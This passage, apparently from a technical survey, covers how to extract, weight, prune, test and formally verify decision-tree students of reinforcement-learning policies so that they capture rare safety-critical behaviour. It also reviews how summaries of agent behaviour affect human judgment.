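The same weight can have different effects in different datasets. Kinská and colleagues start from a table that lists each state once, so a Q-gap weight there ignores frequency. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026), which fits a tree for managing an overloaded language-model service, also starts from a complete table and therefore multiplies the Q-gap by how often each state occurs. Records from runs already contain each state as often as it occurs, so multiplying by frequency there would count it twice.

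### Clipped weights for robot policies

*Think Before You Distill* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets both a cap and a floor on the weights. The method repairs robot policies that became fragile after engineers stored their parameters with fewer bits. The compressed policy controls the robot, and the original policy supplies the correct action in each state. The method scores each state by how much the two policies disagree there and over the next four steps, and trains on the 20% with the highest scores, spread over the whole run. It divides each selected score by the average and clips the result to between 0.5 and 2, so no selected state can count more than four times as much as another. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

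This clip would undo the Q-gap weights if it were applied to the whole warehouse dataset. The average weight is 1.096, so dividing by it reduces a braking record's weight from 99 to 90, and clipping then reduces it to 2. In the mixed leaf, the braking records would have a total weight of 196, against about 4,560 for the ordinary records, so the vehicle would drive on. The method of Ruan and colleagues works differently because selection has already removed 80% of the states.

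In the main test, training on 20% of the states gave a success rate of 75.7%, compared with 74.8% for 40%, 73.0% for 60% and 74.1% for all states. The run on all states lacked the method's "anchor", an extra loss term that keeps the student close to the teacher in ordinary situations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concentrating on a few states. Without the anchor, the 20% version scored 74.4%, almost the same as training on all states. A random 20% with the anchor scored 74.8%. Results typically varied by two or three points between evaluation runs, so the advantage of careful selection is uncertain, and no test measures the effect of the clipped weights separately. The students are also large networks rather than trees. The anchor is still worth borrowing, for example by keeping a fixed sample of ordinary records at full weight.

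### Copying records instead of weighting them

Resampling changes how many copies of a record the dataset contains. For large networks, the choice between resampling and weighting can matter: Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of one class shifted the predictions, while weighting did not. Stromberg and colleagues found that weighting worked better than downsampling for their smaller models, because downsampling throws data away. If an engineer cut the warehouse's ordinary records to 100, only about five of the 5,000 in the mixed leaf would remain, and the data would show almost none of the false braking there.

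Drawing records in proportion to their weights, as VIPER does, interferes with a tree's minimum leaf size. A weighted draw of 100,000 records contains each braking record about 90 times, so copies of one unusual record can fill a leaf that is supposed to need five different records. Test records also need to be set aside before resampling, or copies of the same record will end up in both the training and test data.

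Loss weights avoid both problems, but they require choosing whether the minimum leaf size refers to records or to weight. Scikit-learn offers both. With a minimum of 0.5%, the 100 person states are too few to form a leaf if the minimum refers to records, but their 8.9% of the weight is more than enough if it refers to weight. Dividing all the weights by their average doesn't affect either rule or the splits. It mainly makes caps and floors easier to compare between datasets.

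### What pruning does to rarely used leaves

Pruning can remove a rule that the weights put into the tree. In the visit-based method of Ringer and Tokic, a leaf whose action is to brake for people is among the first considered for removal. The method tests the average reward after each cut, and keeps the leaf only if removing it lowers that average by more than a set fraction of the original tree's reward or takes it below an absolute minimum.

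Suppose an ordinary run earns 10 points, a collision loses 99, and one run in 1,000 includes a person. Removing the braking leaf then lowers the average by about 0.1 points, or 1%, which is within a 5% tolerance. A test of 100 runs may not show this loss, because there is a 90% chance that none of the runs includes a person. If a person does appear, the program rejects the cut but later tries the rejected nodes again. Because each test uses new random runs, the braking leaf has less than a 1% chance of surviving two tests.

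Average reward can be noisy, as results from the spacecraft-landing task show. As Ringer and Tokic's tree shrank from 1,024 leaves to 121, its average reward fell from 236.5 to 136.8, then rose again to 206.4 at 32 leaves. The standard deviation between episodes ranged from about 91 to 164 points in the steps they list. Variation this large would make a rare failure very hard to notice.

Kinská and colleagues avoid the noise by computing the tree's exact value from a model after each cut. They accept a cut if the value from the starting state stays within ε of the best possible. In their example of a robot on a hillside, the exact tree had 21 nodes after they removed irrelevant decisions, and pruning with ε = 0.001 reduced it to five. With the smaller tree, the robot has a slight risk of sliding into an obstacle. With ε = 0.01, nearly half of their 38 test problems needed only one node.

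This guarantee covers the average run, so a tree can meet it while missing a rule that is rarely needed. If a person enters the aisle in one run out of 1,000, a tree that always drives on lowers the probability of a collision-free run by at most 0.001, so it would pass. The solution is to check the tree from starting states that already have a person in the aisle.

Pruning should use the same weights as growing. Cost-complexity pruning keeps the split that separates people from shelves in the mixed leaf at penalties of up to 0.00096 per leaf without weights and about 0.046 with them. A method that counts visits can multiply each visit by its Q-gap, which gives the braking leaf the same weight as one that handles 9,702 routine states. The safest rule is to exempt any leaf that contains high-stakes records from automatic pruning and let a person decide whether to remove it, even if its action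 is the same as its neighbour's. Merging "person crouching: drive on" with "no person: drive on" leaves every prediction unchanged but deletes the only line that reveals the teacher's fault.

### A separate tree for high-stakes states

Another option is to fit one tree to ordinary states and another to high-stakes ones, and use a simple rule to choose between them. The hierarchical safety trees described earlier also begin by classifying the state. With separate trees, an engineer can give five leaves to states with people in the aisle and 25 to everything else, without having to find a weight that produces the same division.

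Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted their power-grid tree only to heavily loaded states, which makes it a high-stakes tree of this kind. They set the cut-off at 85% line load, slightly below the roughly 90% at which the controller starts to intervene, so that the tree would also learn from states approaching danger. They warn that a different cut-off could change the balance between early intervention and unnecessary switching.

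Keeping only the stressed states doesn't remove the imbalance among them. In the tree trained on those states, the largest leaf visible in the upper part covers 89.6% of the samples and always reconfigures the same substation. A tree trained only on high-stakes states could still overlook a rare kind of overload because common ones outnumber it, so it may need weights too.

The selection rule can also cause errors. If it relies on a person detector that misses crouching people, those states go to the ordinary tree, where they get no special protection. The vehicle's behaviour can also change abruptly at the cut-off, and this change might come from using two trees rather than from the teacher. A tree trained without calm states should have a clear label showing the range in which it applies.

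### Sweeping the strength

Since no formula gives the right strength for a tree, it is best to try several and compare the results:

1. Define the high-stakes states and fix the maximum number of leaves. Set aside whole runs for testing, so that near-identical moments from one encounter don't appear on both sides.
2. Fit trees with exponents from 0 to 1.5, using the same floor and cap each time. Repeat each fit on several random selections of the training runs to see how much the tree depends on a few encounters.
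3. For every tree, measure fidelity in ordinary states and in high-stakes states, without weights. List separately the states where the teacher itself appears to be wrong.
4. Plot ordinary fidelity on one axis and high-stakes fidelity on the other, and discard any tree that another tree beats on both.
5. Repeat with a few more and a few fewer leaves.

In the warehouse, the plot would jump at an exponent of 0.86. With the mixed leaf, every lower exponent gives 100% fidelity in ordinary states and 2% in person states, and every higher one gives 95% and 98%, so changing the exponent has no effect unless it crosses 0.86. Adding one leaf gives 100% and 98%, which is better than any weight can achieve with the smaller tree.

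The separate list in step 3 matters because the person states include the two crouching people. The weighted tree raises fidelity in person states from 2% to 98%, but its agreement with the teacher on those two falls from 100% to zero. That is an improvement if the tree will replace the teacher. If the tree is meant to explain the teacher, the sweep should also include weights based on Q-values from outside the teacher, and a tree that disagrees with the teacher on those two records should not count as the best just because it reaches 98% fidelity.

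If the tree will replace the teacher, the reward function already sets the tradeoff between needless stops and collisions, and an engineer can choose the tree with the highest return as long as that tradeoff is acceptable. If the tree will only explain the teacher, somebody has to decide how many ordinary states it may misdescribe in order to show what the teacher does around people. Readers can't infer that decision from the finished tree, so the whole plot should accompany it, with the chosen point marked and the reason for choosing it. If no point on the plot is acceptable, stronger weights won't help, and the student needs more leaves or better features.

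## Checking whether the student captures the safety-relevant behaviour

The sweep over weighting strengths produces a tree and two fidelity figures, one for ordinary states and one for high-stakes states. Most papers on policy extraction report only one fidelity figure, averaged over all states, and the return the student earns when it acts. A student can do well on both measures and still get the dangerous states wrong, and the two measures sometimes rank students differently.

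### What fidelity and return leave out

Qian and colleagues trained three agents to play the spacecraft-landing game LunarLander, one each with the learning algorithms PPO, A2C and DQN (deep Q-network), and fitted three kinds of student to each agent. The table gives each student's return as a percentage of its teacher's.

| Teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
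| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

With the DQN teacher, the logistic regression's return was more than four times the tree's, despite its lower fidelity (73.0% against 78.0%). It also doubled the teacher's return, which makes it an attractive replacement but not a faithful account of the teacher. Because it lands much better than the DQN agent, it is a poor guide to why that agent lands poorly.

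*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026), a method for extracting rules from agents with continuous actions, uses a more suitable criterion, which is that the student's return divided by the teacher's should be close to 1. By this measure the logistic regression, at 1.98, is further off than the tree, at 0.46. The ratio is still rough, because adding the same constant to every reward changes it and quite different behaviour can earn the same return. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also found that a smaller average error in the student's actions doesn't always bring a higher return, because errors compound.

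A fidelity score can also describe a different model from the one people read. Qian and colleagues print their LunarLander trees cut to a depth of three so that they fit on the page, but report scores for the full trees. The printed trees have at most eight leaves, and nobody has measured how often they match the teacher.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) describe a student that passed both of the usual checks but still behaved unlike its teacher. The teacher balances a pole on a cart by applying a continuously adjustable force. The student is a tree of depth 7, with an extra input that combines the pole's angle with how fast it tilts. In recorded states, the tree's actions followed the teacher's closely, and when it controlled the cart, it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes. But it did this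 by rapidly reversing the force, while the teacher varied the force smoothly.

The tree chatters because each leaf holds one fixed force. Near the upright position the teacher applies only a slight push, but the tree has only a few forces available, so it overshoots and then pushes back. The reward is one point for every step the pole stays up, so the chattering doesn't lower the return. On a real machine it could cause severe wear, as Al-Tamari and Kadour warn, and someone using the tree as an explanation would think the teacher controlled the pole jerkily.

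Bastani and colleagues found this kind of gap in the teacher too. Their network and their extracted tree both earned a perfect 200 points for balancing a pole, but neither was stable, meaning neither was sure to bring the pole back to rest after a small push. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height.

### A test protocol

A test of safety-relevant behaviour has to look at the rare states directly. It can go in this order:

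1. List the classes of high-stakes state, and choose test states for each class without using the training weights.
2. Ask teacher and student for their action in every test state, and report fidelity class by class.
3. Judge the teacher's action by an outside standard, and count its errors separately.
4. Weight each disagreement by its consequences.
5. Let both policies act from the same starting states and compare the runs.

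The student in this test should be the exact tree that people will read, after all pruning.

Step 1 requires the test states to be chosen independently of the weights used to train the tree, because reusing those weights would hide their errors. VIPER gives zero weight to the two records of crouching people in the warehouse. If an engineer sampled the test states with the same weights, those records would be missing from the test too, and the tree would pass. Better sources of test states are expert rules, incident reports, a record of harm and a search for failures. *DreamTest*, for instance, is a search method that generates episodes with a learned model and uses them to decide which situations to try first in the simulator. A random sample of ordinary states is also worth testing, in case the list of classes is incomplete.

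### How many states a claim needs

Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a share p of the high-stakes states. The probability that n independent test states show no disagreement is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For p = 1%, this falls to 5% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

If the student and the agent agree on all of about 300 high-stakes states, their disagreement rate on such states is below 1% with 95% confidence. If such states make up 0.1% of those the vehicle encounters, a random sample needs about 300,000 states to include 300 of them. The 97.9% figure cited earlier for Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees was measured on 20,000 held-out pairs, which would include about 20 states that rare.

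For the same claim, the test needs 473 states if one disagreement turns up and 628 if two do. The engineer has to fix the number of states in advance, because adding more until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level. Testing several classes also takes more states. To show with 95% confidence overall that the disagreement rate is below 1% in all five classes, the engineer needs 99% confidence for each, which takes 459 states per class if there are no disagreements.

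These numbers assume that the states are independent, but states from the same encounter are not. If 300 test states come from 30 encounters, the cautious sample size is 30, and finding no disagreement in 30 encounters only shows that the disagreement rate is below 9.5%. The same arithmetic applies to whole runs. The 50 successful episodes in Al-Tamari and Kadour are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

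One per cent may also be far too high. At that rate, a vehicle that meets 100 people a day would act differently from its description about once a day. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent high-stakes states. A simulator that can stage varied encounters makes this practical, because computing both policies' actions is quick. Collecting that many real encounters would take the vehicle most of a year.

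Test states used to choose between trees can't also support the final claim about the chosen tree. If an engineer tries forty combinations of weights and leaf counts, one of the resulting trees may match the teacher in all 300 states by luck. The final check of the chosen tree therefore needs a fresh set of states.

### Fidelity by class of state

Research on the fairness of explanations has found the same problem with groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted small decision trees and another readable type of model to black-box classifiers and found fidelity gaps of 0 to 13.5 percentage points between subgroups. The subgroup with the worst explanation was not always the smallest, so an engineer who checks only the rarest class may miss the one where fidelity is lowest.

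*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses two summary figures. One is the largest deviation of any group from the average over groups. The other is the mean difference between pairs of groups:

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{p<j}|Q_p - Q_j|$$

where G is the number of groups and Q<sub>p</sub> is the fidelity in group p. The warehouse shows why neither can replace the full list. In the example with the mixed leaf, the two small trees score as follows.

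| Class of state | Unweighted tree | Weighted tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 95% |
| Person standing | 0% | 100% |
| Person crouching | 100% | 0% |
| Mean difference between classes | 66.7 points | 66.7 points |

The mean difference is identical, although one tree runs over everybody and the other brakes for everybody.

Averages can also hide disagreements within a single leaf. In the tree that Qian and colleagues fitted to their PPO agent for Ms. Pac-Man, one leaf covers 76,141 recorded states. The agent took the leaf's action in 75,899 of them, and a language model that turned the rule into prose described this as a high-certainty case. In the other 242 states the agent did something else. Reading a sample of those would show whether they were harmless ties between actions or moments when a ghost was round the corner.

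### Separating the teacher's errors

Fidelity counts every disagreement between the student and the agent equally, regardless of which is right. An independent standard for the correct action, here that the vehicle must brake for a person, divides the 100 states containing a person into four groups, according to whether the agent and the student each brake.

| Teacher | Student | Unweighted tree | Weighted tree | Effect on an explanation |
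|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 98 | Accurate |
| Right | Wrong | 98 | 0 | Shows a fault the teacher doesn't have |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 2 | Hides a fault |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | Shows the fault |

With more than two actions, the teacher and student can both be wrong in different ways, which needs a separate row. If the student will replace the teacher, the total of the second and fourth rows matters, because the student does harm in those states. If the student will explain the teacher, the total of the second and third rows matters. The third row needs its own sample size, since a handful of cases can't support a claim about how well the tree describes the teacher's faults. If the teacher goes wrong in only 2 of 100 person states, the engineer should stage several hundred crouching people.

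The student can also help find the teacher's errors. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took a rule from an extracted policy, mirrored it so that it applied to the opposite side, and made the teacher follow it instead of its own choice. If the return went up, the teacher had been handling one side worse than the other. For a simulated swimming robot, 61% of attempts improved the return, by at most 4.2%. Because the method compares returns, it finds missed reward more readily than rare harms.

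### Weighting disagreements and running both policies

For the consequences of a disagreement, the natural measure is the Q-gap between the teacher's action and the student's, with Q-values from outside the teacher:

$$C = \sum_{s \in D}\big|\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,\hat\pi(s))\,\big|$$

In the warehouse, the unweighted tree's disagreements add up to 9,702 points and the weighted tree's to 5,198. The weighted tree's total comes from 5,000 needless stops at one point each and two missed crouching people at 99 points each.

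If the tree is meant to explain the teacher, the sum should use absolute differences. With signed differences, braking for the two crouching people would count as a gain of 198 points and cancel 198 needless stops, so the tree would get credit for hiding the teacher's fault. If the tree is meant to replace the teacher, that braking should count in its favour, so signed differences are better. In both cases, the largest individual differences should be listed separately, because 5,000 trivial disagreements outweigh two fatal ones in the sum.

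A list of single states can't show what happens when disagreements follow one another, so the engineer also has both policies drive from the same high-stakes states, with the same random events. For each run, the engineer records the closest distance to a person, any contact, the time of the first disagreement and how often the action switches. Counting the switches would have exposed the chattering pole.

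*DreamTest* (2026) offers a useful way to compare the runs by scoring separately whether its imagined episodes reproduce the agent's actions, follow the same path, and end at about the right time. Its model explained 82% of the variance in the actions in a parking task, but only 64% in a driving task where the agent sees camera images. That is accurate enough to rank situations, because the simulator then checks the chosen ones. A tree used in a safety review usually has no second check, so it needs a stricter standard.

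### Testing the teacher by the tester's values

The protocol needs an outside standard, and Brown and colleagues studied how to turn one into a short test. They compare it to a driving test: a person who knows what matters asks an agent a small number of questions and decides whether its values match. A policy π′ counts as aligned up to a tolerance ε if

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

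Here R is the tester's reward function, and V\* is the highest return that any policy can expect from s under that reward.

One of their tests adapts the critical states of Huang and colleagues. The tester computes Q-values from its own reward and selects every state where the best action beats the average one by more than a threshold t. The agent then gives the action it would take in each selected state, and passes if every answer is optimal by the tester's Q-values. In the four warehouse states with four possible actions, the best action beats the average by 2, 110, 100 and 55 points. With t = 40, the test includes three of these states and excludes the clear aisle. It includes a state with a crouching person because the tester knows that the person is there, regardless of the teacher's belief. The teacher fails the test because it answers "drive on" in that state.

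Comparing the teacher's critical states with the student's would be less reliable. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes no decision but makes every gap between action values ten times as large, so the same threshold would select different states.

Passing the test does not prove alignment. A policy that acts partly at random may answer correctly once and wrongly the next time, and a deterministic policy may go wrong in a state the test didn't cover. Brown and colleagues show that questions about actions alone can never establish exact alignment. Their tests always pass a fully aligned agent but can also pass a misaligned one.

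The threshold, t, also needs careful tuning. At t = 0 the test includes nearly every state, and at a very high t it includes none. Brown and colleagues tried the test on 50 agents with random reward functions in small grid worlds. A low threshold caught more misaligned agents but required many more questions, and the number of questions grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function stayed equally simple. Many questions were redundant because they covered the same danger from neighbouring squares. A method that picks a few informative routes through the grid was almost perfectly accurate with fewer questions. Another method needed questions about only two states in a world with an island.

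Shorter tests like these are a poor fit for an extracted tree. They use fewer questions by assuming that the agent maximises a reward made up of known features, so that its answer at one square by the water shows what it would do at the others. A tree with thirty leaves doesn't maximise a reward, and two neighbouring squares can fall into different leaves with different actions, so a seemingly redundant question can reveal an error. The assumption also doesn't fit the teacher's trouble with crouching people, since the teacher may have the right values but fail to recognise the people. The long list of critical states is therefore the better test for policy extraction, and it should be used on both teacher and student.

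### Proving things about the student

Sampling can only show that a failure rate is unlikely to exceed some limit. A small decision tree allows a stronger check, because a program can examine all of its decisions at once. Bastani and colleagues checked their 31-node tree this way in the simplified Pong game, where the player must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen.

A state of this game consists of the ball's position and velocity (two numbers each) and the paddle's position (one number). Everything moves in straight lines between bounces, and each leaf of the tree prescribes one paddle movement. The possible states therefore divide into a limited number of regions, and within each region a linear formula gives the next state. The property to prove is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the time the slowest ball needs to travel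 down and back up. If this always holds, the ball keeps returning and the tree never loses. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, looks for a starting state that violates the property. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved.

This is how the solver found the starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree loses, despite its perfect score. Bastani and colleagues tried two separate repairs, adding a node to the tree and making the paddle one unit longer without changing the tree. The solver proved both repaired versions correct, and every check took under five seconds.

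The teacher network did not share this fault, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether it loses from other starting states. The teacher therefore does not necessarily share the student's flaws or the properties proved about the student. An engineer can check whether the teacher shares a flaw by starting it in the same state and watching, but no single run can show that it shares a proved property.

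It is also important to check exactly what a proof covers. For a cart that moves to the right while balancing a pole, Bastani and colleagues proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up. The proof covers only the first ten steps of an episode of up to 200, assumes the pole starts close to upright, and uses a simplified, linear version of the physics. The network fell short on stability, so for that property they instead fitted a tree to a classical controller with its own stability guarantees. The resulting tree is a good controller with a proof, but it does not describe the network.

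### A verified tree for a team of drones

Farooq and Iqbal apply this approach to safety claims about the original networks. Their drones have to reach three targets on a grid without colliding. Farooq and Iqbal fit the trees with plain CART on records of ordinary episodes, giving no extra weight to states shortly before a collision. Fidelity was 97.9% with 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, but only 78.2% with the drones' raw observations.

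A probabilistic model checker tested the decision trees against 18 properties for a team of five agents. The trees satisfied 16, including all five safety properties.

| Property | Required | Model with trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the grid | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe distance kept throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
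| All targets reached | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The figures for the networks come from 10,000 simulated episodes, and for safety they are within 0.6 percentage points of the model's.

The model checker relies on several approximations. At each leaf, the model takes the leaf's action with a probability equal to the share of held-out records that agree with it, and otherwise takes a different action at random. To limit computation, the checker examines two drones at a time, represents the others by statistics from 1,000 separate episodes, and adds up the collision probabilities of all pairs. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that these steps don't guarantee an upper limit. For a team of seven, they allow an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over 21 pairs. They describe the total as still well below the 1% limit, but the allowed error alone exceeds it. Even for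 five drones, the same error over ten pairs would raise the estimate from 0.3% to 1.1%.

The properties are also averages over random starting positions. If one start in 200 always led to a collision and all others were safe, the collision probability would be 0.5%, and the team would pass. Farooq and Iqbal point out that the team could be more or less safe from clustered or deliberately awkward starts, and that their program can check those separately.

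To explain why the safety figures match so well, the paper reports that only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occur within two squares of another drone. Disagreements make up 2.1% of all states, so those near another drone make up about 0.15%. How reassuring this is depends on how common states near another drone are, which the paper doesn't give.

| Share of states near another drone | Fidelity in those states |
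|---|---|
| 7% | 97.9% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 71% |

The good collision record suggests that these disagreements seldom cause a crash, no matter how frequent they are, but it doesn't show that the trees describe how the networks avoid crashes.

Simulating the networks directly gives the best evidence that they are safe, and it doesn't require a tree. The 0.2% collision rate from that simulation is based on about 20 episodes with a collision. An auditor can read the trees and use them to explore new questions quickly, but each new answer needs to be checked against the networks.

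### When a guarantee carries over to the teacher

Two deterministic policies that start in the same state and meet the same random events behave identically until their first disagreement. If the teacher causes harm in some episode, then either the student would have caused the same harm, or the two disagreed at some point along the way. This gives

$$p_{\text{teacher}} \le p_{\text{student}} + \delta$$

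where δ is the probability that an episode driven by the teacher contains at least one disagreement. Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case bound, the one that reached 4.2, replaces δ with the number of steps times the rate of disagreement.

Estimating δ directly is less wasteful, but it still doesn't justify bounding the teacher's collision rate through the student. If the student's rate is proved to be at most 0.3% and the teacher's limit is 1%, δ must be below 0.7%. Showing that takes 427 episodes without a single disagreement, and the drone trees average about four disagreements per episode. If the teacher completes those 427 episodes without a collision, the runs already put its collision rate below 0.7%, which is better than the 1% obtained through the student. Agreement on a sample is useful mainly when there are many properties to transfer at once, including some that nobody has formulated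 yet.

In a small enough environment, a program can count the disagreements exactly. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses this to limit how much less a student can earn than its teacher:

$$\text{lost return} \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the share of the teacher's states in which the student and teacher disagree. The limit is certain, with no sampling error, but it can be weak. With R<sub>max</sub> = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1%, it allows a loss of 20 points when the best possible return is 100. The warehouse student that never brakes has an ε of 0.098%.

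Making the student exactly equivalent to the network avoids the problem. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a common kind of network with discrete actions into a tree that makes the same decision in every state. Any property proved or flaw found in one therefore also holds for the other, and verification ran up to 21 times faster on the tree in one task and twice as fast in another. But because the tree has to reproduce every quirk of the network, it may be far too large to read.

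A compromise is to prove agreement only in the safety-relevant leaves. Each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box of states, and a verifier for neural networks can try to show that the teacher takes the leaf's action throughout that box. This could work for the two or three leaves about people in the aisle, but it is slow. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used such a verifier to find how far the state could change before a Pong network switched its action. The verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and hadn't finished a fifth after an hour. The same check on their tree took under three seconds per state.

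If the student will act in the teacher's place, a proof about the student doesn't need to carry over to the teacher. But the model used in the proof can still differ from the real environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn a simplified model of the environment together with a distilled policy, and derive limits on how far the model can differ from the original environment. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) develops this further, and its guarantees apply to the original environment when the distilled policy is the one acting there.

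Engineers who want to keep the network because it performs better can let a verified tree override it. Whenever the two disagree in a state with a person ahead, the vehicle takes the tree's action. A proof that the tree is safe from any such state until the person is out of the way then covers what the vehicle does there, but not what the network would have done. Each override is also a disagreement that the tests missed, so the vehicle should record the state and both actions for the next round of extraction.

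## Showing the high-stakes states to people

A tree that passes all these tests can still mislead people who see only part of it. Few readers will work through hundreds of nodes, so engineers print the top three levels, show a few video clips or have a language model describe a single decision. Each of these selects states a second time, so the presentation can omit a rule about people in the aisle even when the fitted tree includes it.

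### A wrong action is easier to notice than a missing state

Huang and colleagues ran two experiments on what people conclude from an agent's critical states. In the first, 72 people judged policies for Pong. They began by marking which of six game situations they considered critical, and agreed on two. Each person then saw one of six descriptions of a policy:

- a correct set of critical states
- a set in which the policy took a wrong action
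- a set with one critical state missing
- one of two sets that wrongly included a harmless state
- only the statement that the policy wins in 95% of cases

Huang and colleagues built the sets by hand, with at most one error in each. Finally, every participant said whether they would take control from the policy in each of the six situations.

People who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and more often thought it needed help (p < 0.0001 for all three). The missing state had no significant effect on any of these ratings, although the policy would probably miss balls coming from above. Some people may have noticed it, because those who saw a set with a missing or a superfluous state took control slightly more often (p = 0.11). With only about twelve people per description, a modest effect could easily go undetected. Still, the participants had a good chance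 of noticing the gap, because they had just answered a question about a very similar situation.

The second experiment used two neural networks that steer a simulated car on a highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed almost as rarely, once per 640, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. To choose which states to show people, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each policy and kept the 10% with the highest stakes. They sorted these into ten clusters and took the most critical state from each. Of the 60 participants, a third saw these ten states for each policy, a third saw random states and a third watched a one-minute drive.

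Only the people who had seen the critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also reported less trust in the worse policy, but that difference was not significant. They took control from both policies less often than the other two groups did. That is reasonable for the better policy, but the worse one was known to fail in at least two of the seven critical test situations.

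To notice that a state is missing, readers have to compare what they see with a mental list. Huang and colleagues call this burden the main drawback of their approach. In the driving experiment, readers would also have to guess whether a state is missing because the policy doesn't treat the situation as critical or because the clustering picked a different state to represent it. It is safer to print the omission as its own entry, such as "Person crouching: no rule in this tree; the teacher drives on", so that readers have a wrong action to react to.

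### HIGHLIGHTS: an agent in five clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, summarise an agent with short clips, because a single state is hard to judge without its context. With the settings from their experiments, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the agent and keep its 40 most recent states in memory.
2. Score each new state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, or the state scores higher than the weakest clip, add a clip that ends ten states later. If the summary is full, drop the weakest clip.
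4. Ignore the next 50 states as candidates, so that clips don't overlap.
5. Continue for 50 runs.

Suppose a state with a person eight metres ahead qualifies for the summary. Step 4 then prevents the algorithm from replacing it with the more important state a few seconds later, when the vehicle has its last chance to brake. The clip may also end before that moment. Searching complete recordings afterwards would avoid this problem.

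The basic version can also fill the summary with near-copies. In the earlier warehouse table, the edge of the loading dock had a gap of 220 and the states with people had a gap of 200, so all five clips could show the dock. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar clip in the summary and replaces that clip if the new state scores higher. A second dock-edge state is then compared with the first, so a clip showing a person can stay in the summary.

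Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. People saw summaries of two agents, chose one to play on their behalf and earned a bonus for picking the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In the second, with 48 people, the diverse version helped most when people compared the two weakest agents, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high as with the basic version. Participants often explained this choice by pointing to a clip in which the weaker agent made a visible mistake and was caught by a ghost.

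People's confidence didn't reliably reflect how well they chose. In one comparison, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more certain. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary think they have seen enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

The summary can miss rare dangers. If one run in 1,000 includes a person, there is a 95% chance that 50 runs include none. Amir and Amir also warn that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people consider important, as with the warehouse teacher and the crouching people. Comparing two agents' summaries doesn't necessarily help either. *I Don't Think So* points out that agents of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike in their most important states.

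### Do summaries help people catch failures?

Predicting where an agent will fail is harder than picking the better of two agents. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) tested something closer to this harder task in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*. They built a highway agent that drives well in three lanes but always accelerates, or always brakes, in the leftmost lane. They showed 160 people a summary of five episodes, then asked them to choose the scene in each pair of paused scenes where they would take over. People who saw a better-scoring summary chose better (p = 0.02).

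The score measured how well a classifier trained on the summary could predict the agent's actions in other recorded states, so it is an average over ordinary driving. A fault that affects a whole lane changes the score noticeably, but a fault in two records out of 100,000 would hardly change it, so the result provides little evidence about rare failures.

An earlier pilot study by Menkes and colleagues found that when a summary contained collisions, people tended to match it with other scenes of collisions, regardless of the agent's speed and lane changes. A clip of a rare accident can thus make an agent seem accident-prone. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely the situations are, and a caption such as "2 of 100,000 recorded states" would do this.

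Another option is to let people choose the clips. In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), users describe the start and end of a scene and a condition in between, and a program searches a library of recordings for matches. In a test with people who had some knowledge of AI, this worked better than a fixed summary for finding an agent's faults. A safety reviewer could use it to search for scenes with crouching people. But the library has to contain such scenes and the menus need an option for posture, so someone must still anticipate the danger. If a search finds nothing, the program should show whether the vehicle handled the situation without incident or never met it.

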